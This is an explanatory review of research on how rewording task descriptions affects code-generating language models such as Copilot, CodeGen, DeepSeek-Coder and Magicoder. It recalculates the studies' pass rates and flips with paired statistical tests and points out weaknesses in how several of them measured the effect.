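A difference between two pass@1 scores needs a paired test, because both wordings cover the same tasks. The usual choice is McNemar's test, which ignores every task with the same result under both wordings and looks only at the flips. If neither wording is better overall, losses and gains should be equally likely, like heads and tails. For b losses and c gains the test statistic is

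(b − c)² / (b + c),

and for small numbers the tester can calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. Suppose that 24 of the 34 flips in the 200-task example are losses and 10 are gains. A split at least that uneven has a probability of about 2.4% if both directions are equally likely, so the paraphrases probably did lower the pass rate.

With 17 losses and 17 gains, the statistic would be zero even though 34 tasks flipped. McNemar's test in this form detects only a net change in the score, because losses and gains cancel as they do in an average. To find out whether the wording has any effect, the tester can instead use the test to compare whether each task's result changed with the paraphrase and whether it changed on the rerun. Suppose 26 tasks changed only with the paraphrase, 6 only on the rerun and 8 on both. If the paraphrase were no different from another rerun, a split at least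 as uneven as 26 to 6 would have a probability of about 0.05%.

The uncertainty of a flip rate depends mainly on the number of tasks. If 16 of HumanEval's 164 tasks flip, the rate is 9.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 14%. Five paraphrases per task give 820 results, but they aren't independent, because a task that is hard for the model in one wording is probably hard in the others. The bootstrap handles this by resampling whole tasks. It draws 164 tasks at random with replacement, keeps all the results for each drawn task and recalculates the rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the rates form the interval. Bellibatlu and colleagues built their intervals this way, with 2,000 repetitions.

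They also accounted for similarities between models from the same vendor, which supplied seven of their 25 judges in one case. The loss from rewording was clearly above their threshold of two percentage points on all four tasks when they treated the judges as independent, but on only two when they grouped them by vendor. Presenting results from five versions of one code model as five separate confirmations would create the same problem.

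A result that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the study was too small. For each judge and task, Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated the smallest effect they could have detected reliably. In 36 of the 87 cases that met their standard for self-agreement, the measured effect was below that threshold. They call these cases uninformative, which is a better description than "no effect".

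### The model or the scoring?

Some researchers think much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how studies score answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that differed in wording and answer format. The standard scoring method for ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options. The accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 under this method ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when another language model judged whether the answers were right. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

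Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that this raises the same question about the judge, and their results show that judges are sensitive to wording too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found the same in a small test of ten questions with 20 trials each, in which rewording the judge's instructions changed the majority verdict on several questions. However, both findings concern the wording of the judge's instructions, which Hua and colleagues kept fixed while they varied the prompts to the tested models. Human annotators also largely agreed with the judge's decisions in that study.

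The human annotations provide better evidence for the other side. Annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions, but for only 52% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Hua and colleagues present this as high agreement, but it also means that correctness changed at least once on 27% of the questions, while average accuracy hardly moved. Numerical noise may account for part of the 27%, because twelve templates give a model many opportunities to change its answer and the researchers relied on greedy decoding to rule out chance. Both sides can still be right, since strict scoring exaggerated the swings in average accuracy and individual answers changed anyway.

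None of the six benchmarks involves code, but the mathematics benchmark MATH is a useful comparison. Its rule-based scorer simplifies each expression and checks whether it is mathematically equivalent to the reference, and its results were as stable as the language-model judge's. Unit tests are similar because they accept any program with the right outputs. The artefact that Hua and colleagues found should therefore be smaller in paraphrase tests that run the code than in those that compare its text.

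Scoring can still go wrong before the tests run. A chat model may put an explanation before the code when the description is more conversational, and a script that treats the whole reply as Python will record a syntax error. Copilot sometimes added extra methods after the requested one, so Mastropaolo and colleagues wrote a parser that kept only the first valid method. They also counted failed tests, syntax errors and empty replies separately. If a paraphrase mainly increases syntax errors or empty replies, the tester should read the raw output before concluding that the model misunderstood the task.

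## What did the tests on Copilot and the first open code models find?

Mastropaolo and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot on methods from working Java projects, and Wang and colleagues ran ReCode on nine open models with short Python exercises. In both experiments, rewording changed the outcome on roughly one task in twenty, but its effect on the total number of solved tasks was less consistent. These results are for older systems. The open models date from 2021 and 2022, and GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a custom model that has since taken over Copilot's code completion.

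### 892 Java methods and a scripted editor

Mastropaolo and colleagues started with 1,401 GitHub repositories, each with at least 300 commits, 50 contributors and 25 stars, to keep out toy projects. In 214 of them, the latest release compiled with the build tool Maven. From these they selected methods with good test coverage and a comment whose first sentence had at least ten tokens, which left 892 methods from 33 repositories. The methods averaged 154 tokens, with a median of 92, much longer than a typical benchmark answer such as the single line of `incr_list`.

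Copilot had no public interface that a program could call, so the researchers wrote a script that imitated a developer using the editor Visual Studio Code. They made up to four copies of each Java file, one each for the original description, the manual paraphrase and, where they had judged them valid, the PEGASUS and back-translated versions. In each copy, they emptied the method's body and replaced its comment with that copy's description. The script opened each file, put the cursor between the empty braces, pressed return, waited up to 20 seconds and saved whatever Copilot suggested.

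The researchers ran everything twice. In one run Copilot had only the code above the method, as if the developer were writing the file from top to bottom. In the other it also had the code below, as if the developer were adding a method to a finished file. Findings were similar for both, and the paper prints those for the complete file. The three kinds of paraphrase also gave very similar results, so the figures here are for the manual ones.

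| | Reworded: passes | Reworded: doesn't pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: passes | 98 | 14 | 112 |
| Original: doesn't pass | 24 | 756 | 780 |
| Total | 122 | 770 | 892 |

Copilot solved only about 13% of the tasks under either wording. Nearly three quarters of its methods failed a test, about 100 had syntax errors, and in about 30 cases it suggested nothing. A single sentence often can't specify a method of this length. For example, one description says the method checks whether a "hook" has content, meaning an attachment or a result with an error message. To write the body, a programmer would have to find out from the rest of the class where attachments and error messages are stored.

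### Changed code and changed results

Rewording by hand changed the suggested code for 408 of the 892 methods, or 46%. Where the code changed, a median of about 30% of its tokens differed.

With the manual paraphrases, the number of methods that passed rose from 112 to 122. Fourteen methods passed only with the original description and 24 only with the new one, so the outcome changed for 38 methods. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 14% of the time. The paraphrases therefore changed which tasks Copilot solved, but they did not clearly change the total.

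In the abstract of their paper, Mastropaolo and colleagues summarise the effect on correctness as "±28%", which is easy to misread as a rise or fall in the pass rate. That rate only went from 12.6% to 13.7%. The 28% is the share of flips among the methods that passed under at least one wording:

38 / (98 + 14 + 24) = 38 / 136 = 27.9%

This share is high partly because Copilot solved few tasks. If a system solved 800 methods under both wordings and had the same 38 flips, the share would be 38/838, or 4.5%. Copilot's flip rate across all 892 methods is 4.3%.

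The true share of methods whose behaviour changed lies somewhere between 4.3% and 46%. Some of the changed code certainly did the same job. When the researchers compared Copilot's suggestions with the projects' own code, they found a version of `removeListener` that left out a check the original performs. The check is redundant because Java's `remove` already does nothing when the item isn't in the list, so the two methods behave identically despite a CodeBLEU score of only 0.45.

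In other cases, the tests missed a real difference. The project's `translateAllPositive` shifts the two-dimensional coordinates of atoms, while Copilot's version also shifted three-dimensional ones and still passed. Two suggestions may therefore behave differently even when both pass or both fail, and the flip rate doesn't count these differences.

### How much of the 46% could be chance?

The researchers planned to send Copilot each description only once per context, so they did not measure how often its code changed when the description stayed the same. They planned for at most 6,934 requests, covering 892 original descriptions and up to 2,575 paraphrases in two contexts each.

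Other studies from the period show that Copilot sometimes gave different answers to the same task. *Evaluating the Code Quality of AI-Assisted Code Generation Tools* (2023) reports that Copilot sometimes solved a HumanEval task almost correctly and at other times answered the same task with `pass`, a Python statement that does nothing. For *GitHub Copilot AI pair programmer* (2022), researchers gave Copilot each textbook problem six times and collected up to ten suggestions per attempt. Some correct solutions to the same problem were very similar but not identical. For example, two versions of insertion sort differed mainly in whether the program first stored the length of the list in a variable. The measure used in the Copilot paraphrase study would count such a pair as changed code.

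Neither study gives a rate that could be subtracted from the 46%. The textbook study is also a poor match for the Java study because it collected ten suggestions at a time. *copilot internals*, a programmer's analysis of version 1.57 of the Copilot extension, reports that a side panel requested ten suggestions by default, while the text at the cursor came from a request for one to three. The Java study's script used the suggestion at the cursor, and answers to a request for a single good suggestion may well have varied less.

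Chance alone probably changed Copilot's code in no more than about 46% of cases. Copilot returned the same code for 54% of the methods even though the manual paraphrases reworded many descriptions heavily, and identical requests would probably have produced code at least that stable. But the true figure for chance could be anywhere from near zero to most of the 46%. It is also unclear how many of the 38 flips were due to chance, since a method that Copilot solved in half of its attempts would often have flipped without any rewording.

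According to *copilot internals*, the extension stored the model's answers and reused them aggressively. A tester who measured the baseline by submitting the same file twice in one session might therefore have received the stored answer and concluded that Copilot was perfectly repeatable.

### The rest of the prompt

The 54% also suggests that Copilot got much of its information from outside the description. It had the method's signature and the surrounding class, and the extension could add the file's path and similar passages from other files in the project. Copilot also used a small statistical model to decide whether to send a request at all, based on 11 features, including whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion and how long ago. Some of the 30 or so empty answers may therefore have been unrelated to the wording.

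*Evaluating the Code Quality of AI-Assisted Code Generation Tools* deleted the docstrings from HumanEval and found that Copilot's correctness did not fall on 45% of the tasks. Copilot must have failed some of these tasks even with the docstrings, but for others the function's name was enough to show what the code should do.

In *Piloting Copilot and Codex* (2022), Döderlein, Khelladi and colleagues compared rewording with other changes to the prompt. They called Copilot's server directly and sent it only the prompt, the file's name and the programming language. In one edit, they replaced the first verb of each sentence in the HumanEval descriptions with an alternative proposed by a language model. They made this edit on prompts without example calls, so the right baseline is the original prompt without its examples.

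| Change to the prompt | Copilot, pass@1 on HumanEval |
|---|---|
| None | 31.1% |
| Example calls removed | 30.5% |
| Example calls removed and first verbs replaced | 26.8% |
| 60% of the words removed, least important first | 28.1% |
| Description translated into French | 26.2% |
| "Write a quick algorithm to solve this problem." added | 22.0% |
| Standard header lines added above the code | 17.1% |
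| Line naming an unknown author added above the code | 17.7% |

Copilot solved six fewer of the 164 tasks when verbs were replaced. It solved 23 fewer when two header lines were added, although these only state how to run the file and how its text is encoded, and contain no information about the task. This strengthens the suspicion that any extra text could have produced part of COCO's effect on Copilot. The header lines barely changed the raw Codex model's score (from 22.4% to 23.1%), so Copilot's sensitivity may have come from the way the product prepared its prompts or from the particular model it used.

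Single examples can mislead, as the sentence about a quick algorithm shows. On the task `choose_num`, which asks for the largest even number in a range, Copilot's program returned the smallest one. Adding the sentence fixed the program, but over the whole benchmark it lowered Copilot's score by nine points.

Döderlein and colleagues could neither set nor find out Copilot's temperature, but they could set Codex's. Lowering it from 1 to 0.2 raised Codex's pass@1 on unchanged descriptions from 22.4% to 38.8%, a bigger difference than any of their edits to the text produced at the default temperature.

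### Back-translation on nine open models

Wang and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown settings by running open models with greedy decoding. They tested GPT-J, two versions of InCoder and six versions of CodeGen. CodeGen came in three sizes (2, 6 and 16 billion parameters), each with a "multi" version for several programming languages and a "mono" version trained further on Python.

For CodeGen-16B-mono, the strongest of the nine, pass@1 on HumanEval fell from 0.305 to 0.244, a relative drop of 20%. In whole tasks, that is a fall from 50 to 40. The published Robust Relative of 10.98% means that 18 of the 164 tasks flipped. Losses minus gains must equal 10 and losses plus gains 18, which gives 14 tasks lost and 4 gained. The same arithmetic works for every model on both benchmarks:

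| Model | HumanEval (164 tasks): solved before → after | Lost / gained | MBPP (974 tasks): solved before → after | Lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B-mono | 38 → 35 | 5 / 2 | 309 → 296 | 37 / 24 |
| CodeGen-2B-multi | 23 → 19 | 7 / 3 | 186 → 181 | 32 / 27 |
| CodeGen-6B-mono | 43 → 39 | 9 / 5 | 352 → 351 | 39 / 38 |
| CodeGen-6B-multi | 32 → 26 | 8 / 2 | 215 → 216 | 29 / 30 |
| CodeGen-16B-mono | 50 → 40 | 14 / 4 | 396 → 377 | 40 / 21 |
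| CodeGen-16B-multi | 32 → 25 | 8 / 1 | 235 → 224 | 40 / 29 |
| InCoder-1B | 17 → 16 | 3 / 2 | 125 → 116 | 24 / 15 |
| InCoder-6B | 25 → 22 | 4 / 1 | 194 → 172 | 40 / 18 |
| GPT-J-6B | 20 → 16 | 5 / 1 | 130 → 125 | 29 / 24 |

An average can hide many changes in individual results. On MBPP, CodeGen-6B-mono solved 352 tasks before back-translation and 351 after, a relative drop of 0.3%, but 77 tasks had changed between solved and unsolved. InCoder-6B had the largest relative drop on MBPP, at 11%. Its 40 losses include the failure on `test_distinct`, but back-translation also turned 18 of its wrong programs into right ones.

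All nine models did worse on HumanEval after back-translation, but the evidence for any single model is limited because the counts are small. CodeGen-16B-mono had 14 losses and 4 gains, and a split this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The only other model below 5% on this benchmark is CodeGen-16B-multi. The nine results are also not independent, because all the models received the same 164 back-translations and six belong to one family.

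Changes in meaning could explain part of the decline. Wang and colleagues did not remove invalid back-translations before the test. Yan and colleagues judged about 88% of HumanEval back-translations usable, though theirs went through French rather than German. If the rate was similar here, about six of the 50 tasks that CodeGen-16B-mono had solved changed meaning. If all six failed for that reason, the valid paraphrases would leave eight losses against four gains, a difference that chance could easily produce.

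Together, the models lost a net 15% of their solved tasks on HumanEval but only 4% on MBPP. HumanEval's descriptions are longer, which gives the translator more text to damage. MBPP's are often clumsy, so translating them into German and back may repair about as many as it harms. It fixed a grammatical slip in `test_distinct`, for example. Nobody has checked either explanation against the individual tasks.

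### Were typos really worse than paraphrases?

ReCode's results seem to rank back-translation among the milder changes to a description. These are the figures for CodeGen-16B-mono on HumanEval, where it solved 50 tasks in their original wording:

| Change to the description | Versions per task | Tasks solved under all versions | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future tense | 1 | 51 | −2% |
| Past tense | 1 | 50 | 0% |
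| Back-translation | 1 | 40 | 20% |
| Synonym substitution | 5 | 33 | 34% |
| Keyboard typos | 5 | 31 | 38% |
| Random capitals | 5 | 29 | 42% |
| All ten docstring changes | 38 | 21 | 58% |

The number of versions listed in the table affects the results, because the model had one chance to fail under back-translation and five under each random edit. The 58% for all docstring changes combined covers seven random edits with five versions each and three fixed edits with one each, so a task counted as failed if the model failed even one of 38 attempts.

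The published figures don't show whether typos or back-translation disturbed the model more, because the 38% loss from typos was measured over five versions. If typos caused failures independently in each version, a loss of about 9% per version would be enough to produce that total, since 0.91⁵ is roughly 0.62. If the same tasks failed every time, a single version would already produce the full 38% loss. The 20% loss from back-translation lies between these limits.

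The changes of tense are a fairer comparison for back-translation, because each also had a single version. Putting the description into the past tense flipped 12 tasks (six losses and six gains), and the future tense flipped 11. These edits barely change the content of a request, so they work much like the meaningless edit that a tester can use as a control in a repeatable set-up. Back-translation flipped 18 tasks, only six or seven more than a change of tense did, but it differed in direction, since most of its flips were losses.

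Changing code in the prompt lowered these models' scores more than rewording the description did. When the prompt contained half of a finished function, small changes to its code, such as inserting a loop that never runs, lowered CodeGen-16B-mono's HumanEval score by 71% in the combined worst-case count.

### Where the two experiments agree

| | Copilot, manual paraphrases | Nine open models, back-translation, HumanEval | Nine open models, back-translation, MBPP |
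|---|---|---|---|
| Flips, as a share of all tasks | 4.3% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Solved tasks lost | 12.5% | 22.5% | 14.5% |
| Unsolved tasks gained | 3.1% | 1.8% | 3.4% |

The flip rates are similar, considering that the experiments used different programming languages, kinds of task, systems and methods of rewording. In each experiment, a single new wording caused the system to fail between one in eight and one in four of the tasks it could solve. A few percent of the unsolved tasks were solved after rewording. The overall flip rates are low mainly because these systems failed most tasks under any wording.

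Copilot did slightly better with the new descriptions, while the open models mostly did worse. The manual paraphrases may have been clearer or more informative than the originals, because their writers could see the finished code. But Copilot's results with PEGASUS and back-translation were much the same after the researchers removed the invalid paraphrases. This makes it more likely that unchecked translation errors caused part of the open models' decline, although the tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion.

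The designs also support different claims. The Java study is closer to what developers experience because it used real projects, a commercial product and rewordings that people wrote or checked. But Copilot might have produced different code even if the wording had stayed the same, so no particular change can be attributed to the rewording. ReCode used greedy decoding, which makes the altered text by far the most likely cause of a flip, but its tasks are short exercises and the text may have changed in meaning as well as in wording.

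ReCode also found that larger CodeGen models solved more tasks under every altered version, but that more of their results changed, which Wang and colleagues took as a possible sign of overfitting. A simpler explanation is that a model that solves more tasks has more tasks to lose. Counting only the tasks that each model solved in the original wording allows for this. By this measure, back-translation made the mono models lose 13%, 21% and 28% of their solved tasks on HumanEval as their size grew from 2 to 16 billion parameters. On MBPP, which has six times as many tasks, the corresponding losses were 12%, 11% and 10%.

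## How sensitive are later language models to rewording?

The best model in the ReCode experiment solved 50 of HumanEval's 164 tasks. Later studies test models that solve more than 100, and several report results for paraphrases separately from those for typos and spacing errors. When researchers averaged over many generated programs, paraphrasing usually lowered a model's pass@1 by less than 15% of its original value. Some studies' main figures are larger, mostly because they combine different kinds of change or count chance variation as an effect of wording.

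### Changes that programmers consider realistic

In *NLPerturbator*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) set out to test only variation that occurs in practice. They collected 25 kinds of change from 43 papers and their own experience, and showed an example of each to programmers and researchers. They kept the 18 kinds that at least half of the 52 respondents with valid answers considered realistic. Synonym substitution got the most support, at 96%. Most respondents rejected several kinds of random letter scrambling that earlier robustness studies had used.

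Producing realistic synonyms automatically was harder. A tool that used WordNet gave natural wording for only 21% of HumanEval tasks and 41% of MBPP tasks. In one description it replaced "odd", as in odd numbers, with "queer". The researchers used a trained paraphraser called Parrot to reword whole sentences, but about half of its HumanEval outputs didn't count as rephrasing. One only dropped "the" and a full stop. Two of the researchers therefore read every altered prompt and rewrote the faulty ones by hand.

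They tested six open models with about 6 to 16 billion parameters: InCoder, Code Llama, CodeGeeX2, CodeGen2.5, StarCoder and WizardCoder. Each model wrote 15 programs per prompt at a low temperature (0.2). The table shows the six models' average pass@1. The synonym averages are recalculated from the individual models' scores because the printed averages don't match them.

| Change to the description | HumanEval | MBPP (427 tasks) |
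|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 47.1% |
| Synonyms | 31.2% | 46.3% |
| Sentence rephrased | 30.0% | 46.4% |
| Request turned into a question | 30.3% | 44.2% |
| Keyboard typos | 30.1% | 45.7% |
| Extra spaces between words | 31.3% | 46.7% |

After rephrasing, the models solved an average of about three fewer tasks on each benchmark. The drop on HumanEval is unlikely to be sampling noise, because its standard error is at most about 0.6 points with 15 programs per task and six models. But the effect is small, and typos lowered scores about as much on HumanEval and more on MBPP.

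The average decrease of 4.8% to 6.1% in the paper's abstract covers only one kind of change, turning the request into a question. The two figures are the relative drops on HumanEval and MBPP. Across all the changes tested, the average score fell by about 3% on HumanEval and 2% on MBPP. The largest drop, 21.2%, was also for questions. InCoder's score on MBPP fell from 19.7% to 15.6% when "Write a function" became "Can you write a function".

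WizardCoder had extra training on instructions, and phrasing docstrings as questions barely affected it. Its score stayed the same on HumanEval and fell by one point on MBPP. InCoder did much worse, perhaps because it was trained mainly to continue existing code and may have seen few docstrings phrased as questions. WizardCoder still failed on individual tasks. When told to write a function that finds "whether the parity of a given number is odd", it wrote one that correctly returned True for odd numbers. With "Can you" in front of the same request, it wrote one that returned True for even numbers.

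### How many words can change before the program does?

Chen and colleagues fixed the amount of rewording and counted the failures. Paul and colleagues instead looked for the smallest rewording that makes a model fail. Their paper dates from November 2026, but the models they tested are much older: Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon.

Let t be the original description and x a variant of it, and let ‖x, t‖ be the distance between the two texts. The model fails on x if its program for x is not functionally equivalent to its program for t. The minimal distance to failure is

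Δ(t) = min { ‖x, t‖ : the model fails on x }.

A variant is safe if the model fails neither on it nor on any variant closer to t. The maximal safe distance is

∇(t) = max { ‖x, t‖ : x is safe }.

Suppose a description has variants at distances 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, and the model first fails on the one at 0.5. Then ∇ is 0.3 and Δ is 0.5. The two values coincide for images because a picture can change by an arbitrarily small amount, but sentences change a word at a time, so there can be a gap between the values where no variants exist.

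The search for these two distances works as follows:

1. Replace up to five words of the description with near neighbours in GloVe, a set of word embeddings, to create a pool of variants.
2. Sort the variants by their distance from the original.
3. Generate a program from the original, then one from each variant in turn, starting with the nearest.
4. Run each new program and the first program on automatically generated tests for both, and stop at the first difference in output.
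5. Record the distance of the failing variant and of the last one before it. If no variant fails, create more.

Paul and colleagues applied this to 900 Java tasks, 600 from textbooks and 300 from real use, using ten distance measures. With the Euclidean distance between text embeddings, the average Δ was 0.53 for Gemini Pro and 0.40 for Llama 2, so Gemini Pro tolerated larger changes. The differences between Gemini Pro and all three other models were statistically significant on only one of the ten measures.

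To make the distances easier to interpret, the researchers counted the replaced words in the first failing variant. The average was between two and three words for most measures. They conclude that a model usually still produces correct code after a smaller change.

One of their own results contradicts this conclusion. When they sorted the variants by the number of replaced words, the first variant to fail had an average of 1.4 replaced words for Codex, 1.3 for Gemini Pro and 1.1 for Llama 2 and Falcon. Every variant has at least one replaced word, so an average of 1.1 means about nine tasks in ten failed after a single replacement. Sorting by the other measures often puts a variant with two closely related replacements before one with a single distant replacement, which raises the count.

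A bigger problem is that some replacements change the meaning of the request. In a request to replace one character with another, "character" became "protagonist". The second-nearest neighbour of "write" is "read", so a request to write a Java program can become a request to read one, and a model could follow it correctly without writing any code. Another sample changes "with another character" to "with a character", which drops the requirement that the two differ. The figure of two to three words therefore measures tolerance of partly garbled requests, and it could be much higher for sensible synonyms.

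The search may also have missed failures closer to the original, which would make a model look more tolerant than it is. The proof that the search finds the true minimum assumes that the pool contains every variant up to the first failure. A 17-word description has 85 variants with one word replaced by one of its five nearest neighbours, and 3,400 with two words replaced, but the average pool contained only 236 variants.

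Random variation between runs has the opposite effect. The algorithm generates a program from the original description only once, so it doesn't measure how much programs vary when the wording stays the same. It needed about 14 or 15 requests per task. If one in 14 identical requests produced a program that behaved differently, the search would stop after about 14 variants even if wording had no effect. Paul and colleagues also found that models tolerated less rewording on tasks with more complex solutions and on topics such as multi-threading. This is consistent with a real effect of wording, but programs for harder tasks probably also vary more between reruns.

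### Ten paraphrases per task from GPT-4o

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind ReCode, produced 12,834 altered versions of the HumanEval prompts for *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment*. Many of these changed function names, variable names or example calls, and 1,640 are true paraphrases. To make the paraphrases, the researchers asked GPT-4o to rewrite each description in ten ways without changing its meaning. They report no separate check that it did so. Five open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters then wrote ten programs for every version.

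| Model | Original | Paraphrases | Synonyms | Typos in the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 68.0% | 60.1% | 65.2% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 57.6% | 54.1% | 57.6% | 57.5% |
| Code Llama | 22.0% | 19.0% | 17.7% | 18.9% |
| CodeGen | 21.8% | 19.3% | 18.3% | 18.7% |
| InCoder | 7.9% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 7.1% |

Paraphrases lowered the scores of the two strongest models more than typos did. DeepSeek-Coder lost nearly eight percentage points from paraphrases. The standard error of its original score is at most 1.2 points, so sampling noise cannot explain a drop that large. Llama 3.1 lost about three and a half points from paraphrases and almost nothing from typos or synonyms. A capable model can probably still understand a sentence with a typo because the rest of the sentence is intact, but GPT-4o could restructure the whole description when paraphrasing it. The three weaker models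 did about equally badly with all three kinds of change.

Some of the losses may come from invalid paraphrases, which change the meaning of the prompt. If every invalid paraphrase caused a failure, about 12% of the paraphrases would have to be invalid to explain all of DeepSeek-Coder's drop. But Llama 3.1's score fell by only 6% on the same paraphrases, so changes in meaning probably explain at most half of DeepSeek-Coder's drop.

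The researchers also asked GPT-4o to make the descriptions more accurate, this time showing it the function signature and test cases. DeepSeek-Coder scored 60.2% with these descriptions, almost the same as with the plain paraphrases. One possible reason is that the model knows the original HumanEval wording from training, so any departure from it lowers the score.

Two of the study's measures are harder to interpret than the averages. The first, Mutation Bias, is the average absolute difference between the number of correct programs for the original and the number for each variant. As a percentage, it was 16.7 for DeepSeek-Coder under paraphrasing. Wang and colleagues cite the fact that it is never zero as evidence that rewording matters. However, they sampled at a temperature of 0.8, where two batches of ten programs often differ by chance. If a model solves a task in half of its attempts,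 two batches with identical wording will differ by an average of 17.6 percentage points. Misspelling variable names hardly affected DeepSeek-Coder's average score but still gave a Mutation Bias of 8.8, so perhaps half of the 16.7 is noise.

The other measure takes the best pass@1 among all the variants of a task. With paraphrases, DeepSeek-Coder's score rose from 68% to 78% on this measure, and the researchers present the rise as a sign that a better wording often exists. But the highest of ten noisy results will exceed the average even if all ten wordings are equally good. Misspelled function names gave a best score of 79%, though they are unlikely to be better than correctly spelled ones.

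The paper's opening example has the same weakness. Adding "Avoid the empty string" to a task about the prefixes of a string raised the number of correct programs from three to six out of ten. If the addition had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The addition also states a condition that only the example call had implied, so it isn't a paraphrase.

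### Java, C++ and JavaScript

Most of these tests use Python. Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, moved the HumanEval tasks and ReCode's changes to Java, C++ and JavaScript, with more than 700 tests per task. They ran two sizes each of InCoder and CodeGen, along with two newer models of about 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Coder and Magicoder. (They also had Magicoder repair the altered descriptions, with little benefit.)

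They made five versions of each task for every kind of change and counted the task as solved only if the model's programs for all five passed. The table shows the share of the original score that the two newer models lost under this rule.

| Change to the description | Magicoder: Java, C++, JavaScript | Qwen2.5-Coder: Java, C++, JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 19%, 21%, 27% | 41%, 25%, 37% |
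| Back-translation | 26%, 23%, 42% | 47%, 25%, 34% |
| Keyboard typos | 39%, 38%, 51% | 58%, 35%, 52% |
| Synonyms | 43%, 40%, 49% | 70%, 45%, 48% |

Chance may explain part of the large losses under back-translation and the change of tense. Each method gives the same text every time, so its five "versions" are copies of one prompt. The model answered them at a temperature of 0.2, and a single chance failure is enough for a task to count as lost. The original score seems to come from only one attempt per task, because it is the same under a more lenient rule.

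As in ReCode, changing to the past tense can serve as a rough control. On average, the two models lost only 4.5 percentage points more from back-translation than from the tense change, and in C++, Qwen2.5-Coder lost exactly the same share from both. Much of the apparent damage from back-translation may therefore come from the five-out-of-five rule.

The more lenient rule counted a task as solved if at least three of the five programs passed. Under this rule, Magicoder's average loss across all ten kinds of change to the description fell from 32–41%, depending on the language, to 6–11%. Qwen2.5-Coder's fell from 34–52% to 7–14%. These averages include typos and random capitals.

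Rabbi and colleagues also found that larger models were not reliably less sensitive to rewording. Back-translation hurt the larger version of InCoder less than the smaller one in Java and C++, but more in JavaScript. It hurt the larger version of CodeGen more in Java and JavaScript, and slightly less in C++. None of these four models solved more than about 25 of the 164 tasks in any language, so each comparison depends on only a few tasks. The results are weak evidence about how size affects stronger models.

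They also conclude that semantic changes disrupt a model at least as much as syntactic ones. This is hard to judge because their grouping of changes to descriptions puts typos and stray spaces together with back-translation and synonyms. The average for changes to code depends heavily on one edit, the insertion of code that never runs, after which Magicoder lost 96% of its Java solutions. It lost about a fifth when a variable was renamed, slightly less than the 26% it lost after back-translation. The code edits also started from half-written functions, which the models completed far more often even without the edits.

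The differences between languages are equally unstable. The researchers describe Java as the most resilient language and C++ as the most fragile. But for changes to the description, both Magicoder and Qwen2.5-Coder lost the smallest share in C++, and Qwen2.5-Coder lost the largest share in Java.

### Frustrated and formal requests

People also word a request differently depending on their mood and personality. *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who writes at two in the morning, "I'm stuck on this recursive problem", and asks for ideas on finding the longest increasing subsequence. A more formal colleague would ask for a function that computes the subsequence's length. Both want the same program, so the requests count as paraphrases even though one contains irrelevant personal detail.

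The researchers wrote templates for eight emotional states, including focused, tired, anxious and frustrated, and combined them with personality profiles covering technical outlook, experience and collaboration style. For example, a junior programmer's version uses concrete expressions and asks for guidance, while a senior architect's uses more complex, structural language. Each of the 164 HumanEval tasks got 30 variants at each of three strengths, from light vocabulary changes to a substantial rewrite, or 14,760 variants in total. The function's interface stayed largely fixed, but some parameters could be renamed, so some variants change more than the description.

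Fourteen models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families wrote 16 programs for each variant. For models that reveal their output probabilities, Ma and colleagues gave more weight to programs the model considered likely:

weighted score = Σ_j π_j · I_j

Here π_j is the model's probability for program j, rescaled so that the 16 values add up to 1, and I_j is 1 if the program passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. A correct program therefore adds little to the score if the model gave it a low probability. The researchers compared these scores before and after rewording, and combined the results for the three strengths into one stability score between 0 and 1.

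They conclude that performance and stability are "decoupled" because the correlation between the two across the 14 models was −0.43 and not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Fourteen models are too few to support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for such a correlation runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.1, so the data are compatible both with no relationship and with a strong tendency for better models to be less stable.

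A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a stability score of 0.646, higher than those of larger models. This may be due more to how stability is measured than to the model itself. The score is based on differences in pass rate, and a weak model has fewer successes to lose, as with the smaller CodeGen models in ReCode.

### How much does the code itself change?

Paleyes and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, the newest closed model in these studies, along with GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and the open Llama 3.3 70B. They measured how much the code changed using TSED, a syntax-tree similarity score, but did not test whether the code was correct.

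They used 62 tasks: 20 older ones from the programming website LeetCode, 20 that appeared there in March 2025, and 22 open-ended ones of their own. For every task, they generated five programs from the original description and five at each level of rewording, all at temperature zero. They compared every program from the original description with every program from each level of rewording. They also made this comparison for the unchanged description, which gives a rerun baseline. The baseline was about 0.9 for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other two models varied more when the wording stayed the same.

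The researchers varied the share of characters with typos in the description from none to all, and did the same for the share of words replaced by synonyms. They also had Gemini write paraphrases, which they sorted into three levels by how much wording each shared with the original.

With typos, similarity fell quickly and levelled off at about 0.3 once 60% of the characters had changed. With synonyms, it dropped noticeably at the lowest rate, 10% of the words, and then declined slowly. Even at the highest rates, it was just below 0.5 for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku and still above 0.6 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Paraphrases followed the same pattern, with a clear drop at the mildest level and little further change. This suggests that changing the original wording at all matters more than how much it is changed.

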